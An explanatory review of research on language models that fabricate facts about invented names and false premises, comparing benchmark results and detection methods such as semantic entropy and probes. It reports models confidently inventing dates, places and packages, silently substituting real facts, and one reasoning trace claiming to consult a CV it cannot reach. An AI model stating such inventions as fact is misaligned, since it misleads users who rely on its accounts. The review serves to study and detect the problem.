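| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |
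| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, has the widest gap between how often it confirms that invented entities exist and how often it names a location for them. On its lowest effort setting, it confirmed the existence of fewer than one in twenty but named a location for four in five. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions, by margins ranging from slight to substantial, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer.

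The figures most relevant to the Dock Hill question are for dates in the category Jung and Gonen label "social issue", which contains the strike. On average, the six core models gave a date for 19% of the invented events in this category. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 4% and Gemma 3 12B for 64%, so whether a user gets a false date depends heavily on the model.

### Size and specialised training

Larger models know more, but they are not always better at noticing a name they have never read. In the Qwen 3 family, performance improved with size up to 14 billion parameters. The 32-billion version did worse than the 14-billion one on every question, and it invented locations for entities more often than the smallest version, which has 1.7 billion parameters.

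The results for the two Llama models in the table also suggest that a larger model can do worse, but the two come from different releases, so Meta's post-training could account for some of the difference. Bang and colleagues tested both releases at the same size. Their *HalluLens* includes 8,000 invented species and medicines, made by mixing words from real names, and 1,950 businesses, events and products that language models made up. The models are asked for information about each one, and the score is the share of replies that treat it as real. The last column of the table comes from the *HalluLens* questions about Wikipedia pages, and all of those questions have answers.

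| Model | Accepts mixed names | Accepts names made up by language models | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69% | 10% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 91% | 76% | 1% |

Among the Llama 3.1 models, the middle size, with 70 billion parameters, accepted the most mixed names (41%), and the largest accepted the fewest. Llama 3.3 accepted 67% at the same 70 billion parameters. This increase is larger than the one from 8 to 70 billion parameters within Llama 3.1, so post-training seems to matter at least as much as size.

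Version 3.3 also declined far fewer answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models showed the same trade-off in *PhantomBench*. But a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3 Haiku declined 64% of the answerable questions and still accepted 69% of the mixed names. Bang and colleagues note that Claude models often hedged in such replies. In one, the model described the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering species native to Mexico without hedging, then added that it could confidently provide little more. All of these models date from 2024, so the table is more useful for comparing them than for judging current products.

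Specialised training has mixed effects too. Jung and Gonen tested three models trained on medical or legal text, and general models from the same family, on invented terms from the relevant field.

| Field | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

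It isn't clear from the results why two of the three specialised models got worse. Reading more legal text may make the parts of an invented legal term more familiar. The extra training may also have weakened what the general model had learned about abstaining, since fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can have that effect. MedGemma shows that a developer can avoid the problem, but anyone choosing a specialised model for a hospital or law firm would have to test for it.

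### The Delta Air train crash

One of the invented accidents is the "Delta Air train crash". The name probably joins the common ending "train crash" to part of the name of a real Delta Air Lines accident. An airline doesn't run railways, so a careful reader might suspect a mix-up. Three models replied as follows when asked for the location:

- Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster".
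- Mistral 7B said it wasn't a widely known aviation incident, but went on to describe a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017.
- Qwen 3 8B said there didn't appear to be a well-documented event of that name. It then mentioned a Delta plane that was briefly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near the airport in Atlanta.

Gemma's reply is an ordinary fabrication. The other two replies are harder to classify, because both express doubt about the name and then offer an incident that would explain it. Each incident includes a train and a Delta connection, so the parts of the name apparently still influenced the text after the full name had been called into question. A user might well believe that the Los Angeles collision happened, since it has an exact date and sounds more credible than the event they asked about.

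Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions for false claims. Of these, 23 made specific claims about something related, and 11 of those 23 included a claim that was false or about something that doesn't exist. That is 17% of the abstentions, though with so few replies the true share could plausibly be from 10% to 28%. Fabrication rates that count only full acceptance of the invented name therefore miss some false statements.

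### Familiar parts

The obvious explanation is that the parts of an invented name are familiar even though the whole is not. Jung and Gonen tested this by measuring how often seven open models fabricated information about each name, using 28 replies per name, and comparing that rate with several properties of the name. Models fabricated more about names to which a language model assigned a higher probability (a correlation of 0.19) and about names that more closely resembled the real one they came from (0.21). They fabricated less when a word in the name was unlikely given the words before it (−0.20). All seven models showed the same three tendencies.

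The correlations are real but weak. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how names rank. This probably understates the effect of familiar parts, because the method was designed to produce plausible names, so few in the test are obviously absurd. Names ranging from perfect imitations to nonsense would probably show a stronger correlation.

Two sets of invented medical names allow a clearer comparison. One contains names made of whole medical words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas", and the other contains blends in which no whole word survives, such as "Airsicol" and "Convulorrhea". The six core models explained 47% of the names in the first set as if they were real and 22% of those in the second. However, the second set may include more names that sound like drugs, and some models are more cautious about drugs. Bang and colleagues found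 that the Gemma models refused to discuss medicines whether or not they existed. These safety refusals lower the percentage just as recognising an invented name does.

*HalluLens* offers similar evidence with a similar weakness. All 13 models it tested accepted mixed names more often than names invented by language models, by 58% to 24% on average. The mixed name *Penapis lusitanica*, for an invented animal, combines words from real species names, while JetPrintIMIO, a printer brand made up by a language model, looks contrived. But the two sets also cover different subjects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of familiar parts from the effect of the subject. There are too many species for a model to have read about them all, and a two-word Latin name looks like a species to almost anyone.

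### Questions that assume the thing exists

A name's familiar parts can't explain why models reply differently to the same name when the question changes. Jung and Gonen suggest that models fabricate more when a question presupposes that the thing exists. They measured the differences between questions but inferred the role of presupposition, since the questions also differ in other ways. For example, a question about whether something exists needs only a yes or no.

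Their own results suggest that presupposition is only part of the explanation. If it were the main cause, date questions should produce many more fabrications than existence questions. They do across the six core models, but most of that gap comes from Gemma 3 12B. Without it, the average fabrication rates are 10% for existence questions and 11% for date questions. Llama 3.1 8B shows the reverse pattern. It confirmed that 10% of the invented things existed but gave dates for only 1% of them. Meaning questions led to the most fabrications, even though some of them, such as "What do you know about the event X?", presuppose less than a question about when the event happened.

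Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a study of medical chatbots that kept the fictional detail the same and changed only the instructions around it. Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each contained one made-up disease, symptom or test. Each case presented the invented detail as a fact about the patient, as might happen if a doctor had misread a note, and no question drew attention to it. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* cites a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Across 300 cases, six chatbots repeated or elaborated on the invented detail between 50% and 82% of the time.

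The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that the information might be inaccurate. According to Mount Sinai, this cut the errors nearly in half. The warning didn't identify which detail was false, so the chatbots must have already been able to doubt some of these terms but didn't do so unprompted. That supports the idea that models tend to accept whatever a prompt treats as settled. The warning may not be a good permanent fix, because about half the errors remained and it might also make a chatbot doubt real but unusual tests.

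The harm an invented answer does also depends on what a doctor does with it. A fabrication rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment as one error each, so the model with the lowest overall rate may not be the one whose errors would harm patients least. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, asked five models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which were about something that doesn't exist, and sorted the unsupported answers into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers.

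Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports how often several of the company's models rejected false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, gives 80.0% for Mythos Preview, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures aren't rates for invented names, because a false premise can also concern a real person or event. They also can't be compared with scores in earlier cards, because Anthropic had made the test harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, have no separate section on false premises, which makes progress hard to follow.

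### Questions with many plausible answers

For terms, questions about a name's origin, its uses and its relation to other concepts all led to more fabrications than questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest another possible reason for this, which they did not test. A question about meaning or use has many acceptable-sounding answers, while a date question calls for a date.

A related explanation may fit better, which is that a model can answer some questions from the name alone. Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model can explain "levamisole dermatitis" as a skin reaction to the drug without having read the term. The reply counts as an abstention if the model says it is guessing from the parts, and as a fabrication if it doesn't. The model can't work out from the name what year someone first described the condition.

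This would also explain why the models fabricated places more often than dates, even though both questions call for a short, specific answer. For invented festivals, Mistral 7B gave a place 57% of the time and a date 33%, and Qwen 3 8B gave a place 34% of the time and a date 11%. The name of one invented festival, the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", strongly suggests its location, and a person who had never heard of it would also guess Melbourne. That guess is reasonable, but stating it as fact still leaves the user believing that the festival exists.

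The name "Dock Hill" gives no clue to the year of the strike, and a question about its date has only one kind of answer. Both should make the model more likely to abstain than if the user asked what the strike was about. In the "social issue" category, the core models did fabricate less about dates (19%) than about meaning (34%).

### Answers about something else

A model may also answer about a real thing with a similar name without mentioning the switch. Jung and Gonen call this silent substitution. In one example, a question about the invented "deathinducing excitation" got an answer about the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. The statements in such an answer could all be true, but the user would probably apply them to the wrong thing.

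They measured one form of this by searching the fabrications from eight models for replies that never repeated the invented name exactly, and found 3,656. In half of these, the name in the reply differed from the invented one by only a few letters. Only 327 replies used a similar name that appears in Dolma. If all 327 had counted as abstentions, the overall fabrication rate would have fallen by less than half a percentage point. Some of these were spelling corrections rather than real substitutions, as when "constantflow element" became "constant flow element".

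Jung and Gonen could not reliably count cases where the model switched to something with a very different name. They also searched only replies that left out the invented name, so their check would miss a reply that named the invented Dock Hill strike but gave it the date of Britain's 1984 strike. Nobody can tell from the reply alone whether the model borrowed the date or made it up, so how often this happens is unknown.

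### Invented things and rare real ones

A real strike like the invented one might have appeared only once or twice in the training text. To see whether models treat invented names differently from rare real ones, Jung and Gonen collected rare real names with no more than 15 matches in Dolma and common ones with at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. Rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with rates on rare real names, but only 0.306 with rates on common names.

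Models may still abstain at different rates on invented and rare names, because two rates can rise and fall together at different levels. But the wording of the abstentions was also similar. The researchers sorted them into five kinds, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting a different name. For the median model, 9% of the abstentions on rare names would have to change kind to match the mix for invented ones. For common names the figure was 43%, partly because models more often accepted that the named thing existed and said the question didn't apply to it.

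This comparison is especially clean for one of the models, OLMo 7B, because its developers pretrained it on Dolma, so a name missing from Dolma is also missing from its pretraining text. Its figures were 5% for rare names and 30% for common ones. So when OLMo abstains, it does so in nearly the same way for a name that never appears in its pretraining text as for one that appears a few times. If other models are similar, developers will find it hard to keep them from abstaining too often on obscure real events.

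*PhantomBench* records only what models write, so we can only infer that recognition signals inside the models explain these results. "Miners' strike" may have suppressed the default reply, as Andrej Karpathy's name seems to have done in Claude. The gap between questions counts against the simplest version of this explanation, because a model that had mistaken the Dock Hill strike for a real event should answer yes when asked whether it happened. GPT-OSS 20B almost never confirmed that an invented entity existed, yet it usually supplied a location. It may detect unfamiliar names fairly well but often fail to use that information when asked about something other than existence. This would fit the experiments in which the direction that detected fake names had little effect on whether the model abstained. Gemma 3 12B confirmed that nearly half of the invented entities existed, so the names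 may pass as familiar in that model.

Researchers could test whether a question's wording affects how a model recognizes an invented name. Ferrando and colleagues found recognition features in Gemma 2 9B, one of the core models in *PhantomBench*. In that benchmark, the model said that 8% of the invented things existed when asked whether they did, but explained the meaning of 25% when asked what they meant. Researchers could record the unknown-entity feature while the model reads the same invented name in both kinds of question. If the feature is equally active in both, the model has registered the name as unfamiliar and answered anyway. If it is weaker when the question assumes the thing exists, the wording has affected recognition itself.

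## Confidence estimates and repeated sampling

A model can treat an invented event as real and still have no strong preference for one date over another. If a user asks when the Dock Hill miners' strike began, dozens of years are plausible, so the model's uncertainty about the year may reveal that it is guessing. Software can estimate this uncertainty from the probabilities of the answer's words, the model's judgement of its own answer, the agreement between several answers, or a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity).

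### The probability of the answer's words

The cheapest estimate uses numbers that the model has already computed. Each token in the answer had a probability when the software picked it, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers usually add logarithms instead, because the products become tiny:

> log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

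Suppose the model answers "March 1984", with a probability of 20% for "March" and 50% for "1984". The whole answer has a probability of 10%. Longer answers get lower probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens, which here gives an average of about 32% per token. A developer can replace the answer with "I don't know" when this average is below a cut-off.

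The number also depends on wording, which is one weakness. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that could answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". The three replies split the probability, so each looks less certain than the answer they share.

Invented events pose a worse problem. Once a reply has begun "The strike began in", the probability of "1984" measures only how likely that year is relative to other years, not whether the strike happened. The probability of the opening words is more informative, because the model could have begun with something like "I'm not aware of" instead, but averaging probabilities over the whole answer dilutes that information.

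### The model's judgement of its own answer

Software can also ask the model whether its answer is right. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2022 under the name P(True). The version that Farquhar and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. The model answers the question several times.
2. A new prompt lists these answers and then repeats the most probable one.
3. The prompt asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false.
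4. The software reads the probability that the model gives to "a" and uses it as the confidence.

The prompt also includes up to 20 example questions with the correct verdicts. Since the reply is a single letter, different wordings of an answer no longer matter. The model can also consider the answer as a whole, so doubt about the strike itself could lower the number.

However, the same weights produce both the answer and the model's judgment of it. If training has linked "miners' strike" closely with 1984, that link can lead the model both to give that date and to judge it correct when checking the answer.

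### Agreement between sampled answers

A model's guesses tend to vary between runs. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA relies on this, and so does semantic entropy, but semantic entropy turns the variation into a score. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups.

To form the groups, Farquhar and colleagues used a second language model. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. "It began in 1984" and "1984" would share a group, while "1912" would start a new one. The semantic entropy is then:

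> SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c) is the probability of group c. The full method adds the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. A simpler version counts the answers in each group, so a group with three of ten answers has a P(c) of 0.3. *HalluScan* (2026), a set of tests for hallucination detectors, also divides the formula's result by its largest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1. The table applies the counting version to ten answers.

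| How the ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy | Divided by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | −1 × ln 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two meanings, 9 and 1 | −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Two meanings, 5 and 5 | −2 × 0.5 ln 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Ten meanings | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the software would accept an answer that nine of the ten samples agree on and reject an even split.

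Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with others on 30 combinations of model and task, using ten samples per question. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all now old. The table shows how well each method separated correct answers from wrong ones, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
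| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording, ignoring meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's final activations | 0.687 |

The counting version did about as well as the full one. It needs only the text of the answers, so the researchers could use it on GPT-4, which didn't expose its probabilities at the time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims. For each claim, the software generated questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each one three more times, and averaged the semantic entropy. This separated true claims from false ones better than P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

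The grouping step can go wrong. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The software put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a probable fabrication.

The amount of computation is a larger obstacle. The model has to write ten answers instead of one, and the software then has to compare them. If all ten differ, the software compares 45 pairs in both directions, which can take 90 calls to the second model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian method for estimating the entropy.

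Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random choice of tokens. Some answers about invented things aren't arbitrary. A model asked where the invented "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" took place could answer "Melbourne" ten times out of ten, because the city is in the name. The semantic entropy would then be zero, even though the festival doesn't exist.

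### Probes that flag names as the model writes

A probe avoids repeated sampling by using the activations from a single run. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum of the activations at a token and converts the result to a probability:

> p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict the semantic entropy that sampling would have given. Later probes predict directly whether a name or date is false.

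Three of the researchers who found recognition features in Gemma also worked on such a probe. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people and landmark court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and citation and labelled it as supported or not. Every token in an unsupported item counted as an example of fabrication. The probe scores each token as the model writes it, so software could highlight a doubtful name or stop the reply before the sentence ends.

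The table shows the AUC of several methods for Llama 3.3 70B. The stronger probe adds small trainable adjustments to the model's layers, which can alter its replies. Obeso and colleagues found that penalizing these changes kept them small with little loss of detection.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
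| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adjustments to the model | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Semantic entropy did no better here than the probability of the words. In the trivia test, this may be because short answers leave little room for different wordings. For the long answers, researchers had to adapt semantic entropy to text with many claims, which is a less natural use of the method.

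An AUC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. On the long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72% of the fabricated names and dates when the researchers let it wrongly flag 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 100 names and dates, ten of them made up, the probe would flag about seven of the fabricated ones and nine of the real ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. Some apparent false alarms may be errors in the labels, though. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as false.

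Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to make Llama abstain on SimpleQA. Without it, Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the reply whenever a token's score passed a cut-off raised accuracy on attempted questions, but reducing fabrications meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers judged that the probes were not yet reliable enough for products. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network and reports better detection.

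Probes work surprisingly well on text from other models. When a probe built for one model scored another model's answers, its AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A developer could therefore check a closed model's output by running an open model over it and using the open model's probe. The small drop also suggests that probes respond mostly to how hard a detail is for any model to get right, and only partly to something specific to the model that wrote it.

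For the Dock Hill question, a probe might flag "March 1984" as unsupported even if the model chose it with high probability, and it might also flag the strike's name if the reply repeats it. But the training prompts were about real subjects, where the model introduces the false detail. In this question the false detail comes from the user, and Obeso and colleagues' results don't show how well a probe handles that.

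### Fabrications that recur

Programmers install packages of one another's code by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. These invented names are a good test of consistency checks because software can look up each one in the registry, so no person or other model has to judge it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models produce 576,000 pieces of code. Of the 2.23 million package names in the results, 19.7% were invented. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each of them ten more times, using four of the models. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back in all ten runs, and in 39% it never came back. A consistency check would probably catch the names that never came back, but even the strictest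 check, which accepts only names that appear in every run, would let through the 43%.

Language models often invent names even when they always pick the most probable token. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), doing this with eight models reduced the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%. If unlucky random choices were the main cause, most of the invented names would have disappeared.

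These are mostly small or old models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave Spracklen and colleagues' prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names were invented, about the same as for the best commercial models in the original study. Churilov ran each prompt only once per model, so the replication doesn't show whether newer models repeat their inventions as often.

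Different models can invent the same names. All five models tested produced the same 104 of the 2,282 invented names, and those 104 account for about 42% of all the times a model gave an invented name. Asking a second model the same question is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Two models can agree on an invented name because they learned from the same tutorials, which may use an informal name for a package, or because they extend the same naming pattern.

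Recurring names are also the most dangerous, because an attacker who knows that models keep suggesting a name can register a harmful package under it and wait for programmers to install it. Churilov found that 25 of the invented names had been registered within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, though researchers or people trying to block attackers may have registered some of the others.

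Asking a model whether something exists can expose some inventions that repeating the original question misses, because the original question assumes the thing exists. Spracklen and colleagues showed four models a mixture of real and invented package names from their own output and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. The results for those three resemble one in *PhantomBench*, where GPT-OSS 20B rarely confirmed that an invented event existed but often gave its location.

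### Confident errors

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty when it has the right one stored. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with trivia questions that a model answered correctly every time they sampled it. They then added a harmless-looking introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and some answers became wrong. They measured the certainty of each answer in several ways, including the probability of its first token and semantic entropy, and chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

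Chat training made Mistral 7B more confident in its wrong answers. In the pretrained version, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 50%. In the chat version, about 20% had a probability of at least 90%. A probability cut-off that works for one version could therefore fail for the other.

Simhi and colleagues excluded questions that the model couldn't answer, so their percentages don't apply to invented names. But their results show that a model's certainty can differ from its knowledge, and *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations on each of these separately. A model has no stored date for an invented strike, but its answer can still have any level of certainty.

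In long answers, an early fabrication can make later ones harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied runs of false claims written by four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the false claims that directly followed another than on the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. A likely reason is that every continuation builds on what the reply has already stated. If it has stated that a strike began in 1984, for example, details that fit that year become more probable.

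Chakrabarti describes this failure as invisible to the model itself. That is too strong, because the entropy fell by only about a third. The number of later fabrications a check would miss depends on the cut-off and on the entropy of the true claims. Still, a developer who tests a detector only on one-sentence answers will probably overestimate how well it works on a page of text.

### Computed and stated confidence

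Users can't see token probabilities or activations, but they can ask a model how sure it is. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reply is informative. They gave models 2,406 definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and asked for the word each one defines. A word counted as a persistent failure if the model didn't produce it in any of 21 attempts.

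Qwen2.5-72B provides another example of repeated samples agreeing on a wrong answer. Given a definition of "unilateralism", it answered "isolationism" all 21 times, so a consistency check would have accepted that answer with full confidence. Yet the model picked "unilateralism" from four options in every order the researchers tried, and produced the word in all 20 samples when told that it began with "u".

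However, the computed signals were useful on average. The table shows how well each one separated failures from successes, given as a range across four models in two languages.

| Signal | When it is available | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of 20 sampled answers | After sampling | 0.73–0.81 |
| P(True) | After one answer | 0.72–0.84 |
| Probe on internal activity | Before answering | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | Before answering | 0.52–0.70 |
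| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | Before answering | 0.50–0.59 |

The models' stated confidence was close to chance, even when the prompt told them to use the whole scale and avoid round numbers. One reason may be that each model gave only between 3 and 19 different numbers, while P(True) took hundreds of values. Much of the information is lost when a model turns its probabilities into a written number.

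The gap is smaller than it looks from the first and last rows, because P(True) and sampling have the advantage of a finished answer. The fairest comparison is with the last three rows, whose estimates all come before the model attempts an answer. In that comparison the ranges overlap, but only the probe and the probability of "Yes" were reliably better than chance.

Xia and colleagues also let 14 models reply that a word was on the tip of their tongue. In English, the models gave this reply between 4 times (Gemma 3 27B) and 1,468 times (Mistral 7B). The number of words that a model failed to produce but could recognise varied only fourfold between models, so how often a model reports this state mostly reflects its style. Whether a model gave this reply also didn't indicate whether it could recognise the word.

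The computed signals are also not necessarily a form of self-knowledge. In the main experiment, the average failure rate of the other five models predicted whether a given model would fail on a word (AUC 0.86 to 0.93) better than a probe on that model's own activity did. This result and the probes that worked across models suggest that such signals mostly measure how hard a question is for models in general.

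The study excluded proper names, so its figures may not hold for invented people or events. Its models also weren't trained to state their confidence. Damani and colleagues' RLCR training brought a small model's stated confidence within 3 percentage points of its accuracy, so developers can make stated confidence more informative through training. Without evidence of such training, a user who asks "Are you sure?" and gets "Yes, 95%" learns very little. Asking in a new conversation whether the Dock Hill strike happened is likely to be more useful, though some models will say it did.

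### What a product could run

A company that hosts its own model can use any of these checks. A developer who pays for access to someone else's model has fewer options, because most commercial interfaces don't provide the token probabilities that some checks need, according to Xia and colleagues.

| Check | Extra work for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | Almost none | Token probabilities |
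| P(True) | At least one more run | Token probabilities |
| Semantic entropy by counting | About nine more answers, plus grouping | Text only |
| Probe | Almost none after training | Internal activations |

*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround for when a closed model's probabilities are unavailable, in which an open model computes the probability of the closed model's answer. But this measures the open model's uncertainty, so the method could flag an obscure true fact that only the larger closed model has learned, and could miss a false association that both models share.

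These studies tested the checks in experiments, so they don't show whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs any of them on an ordinary reply. A confident tone in a reply is therefore no evidence that software compared several drafts or measured the model's uncertainty.

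## Reasoning before the answer

The chain of thought that a model writes before its answer is also called a reasoning trace. For the Dock Hill question, a trace that worked as a check might read:

> I don't recall a strike at Dock Hill. The British miners' strikes I know of began in 1912, 1926 and 1984, and none is named after that place. I should say I'm not aware of it.

The same background knowledge can also lead to a date:

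> This was probably in Britain, perhaps in 1984. The national strike began that March and most pits joined it, so Dock Hill would have joined in March 1984.

What the second trace recalls about 1984 is true, but it concerns a different strike, and it only adds support to a guess.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) includes an example from GPT-OSS 20B. The model was asked about a researcher's recognition by AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low reasoning effort, it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong. While reasoning, it also wrote about checking the researcher's CV, which it could not do.

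On SimpleQA, the model's wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through its low-effort traces and 17% of the way through its high-effort ones. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably came after more tokens, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as appearing earlier. The larger change was in how much the model wrote after it had a guess.

### What AbstentionBench found

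Kirichenko and colleagues assembled AbstentionBench from 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tested 20 models on it. They sorted the questions into six types:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody knows the answer, as with an unsolved problem.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as that some leopards have wings.
- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
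- **Subjective:** the answer depends on personal opinion.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary fact is missing, such as the dog's weight in the prednisone question.
- **Underspecified intent:** it isn't clear what the user wants to know.

The Dock Hill question has a false premise. Many of the other questions test a different skill, such as noticing that a mathematics problem is missing a number, which requires no knowledge of the world.

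The researchers compared models before and after reasoning training. The table shows each model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions and its accuracy on answerable ones, averaged over the datasets.

| Before | After | Abstention rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reward training | Tülu 3 70B | 67% → 66% | 79% → 79% |
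| Tülu 3 8B, before reward training | Tülu 3 8B | 53% → 51% | 74% → 75% |

AbstentionBench reports in its summary that reasoning training lowers abstention by 24% on average. That figure is in percentage points and averages the drops for DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, which both learned to reason by imitating traces from a stronger model. Tülu 3, a series of open models, was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, and its abstention rate fell by only one or two points. The results are therefore much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning lowers abstention than that imitation does.

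The test procedure may also have contributed to the falls. The researchers gave the reasoning models up to 4,000 tokens for the trace and then made them answer. For s1.1, the software added "Final Answer:" at that point, which could make "I don't know" less likely. Llama 3.1 8B, the judge that classified the replies, may also have introduced errors. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, but its instructions included whether the model should have abstained, which could have influenced its verdicts.

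Some of the doubt appeared in the traces but not in the answers, since the judge counted more replies as abstentions when it read both the trace and the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when the problem can't be solved. A better trace may not help much if the model hasn't been trained to let the trace affect its answer.

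OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better than the non-reasoning GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets, although its overall abstention rate was slightly lower (66% versus 69%). This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether an invented thing exists, but fabricated more on other questions. Developers have since replaced all the models AbstentionBench tested, so its percentages don't describe current products.

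### How the training method matters

A developer can train a model to reason and then separately choose how long it reasons on each question. People often merge the claim that reasoning training makes a model abstain less with the claim that reasoning for longer does.

The clearest evidence that reward training can reduce abstention comes from Song and colleagues, who trained four small open models on competition mathematics, with no reward for "I don't know". After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of one set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%, even though every prompt included the instruction to reply "I don't know" when necessary.

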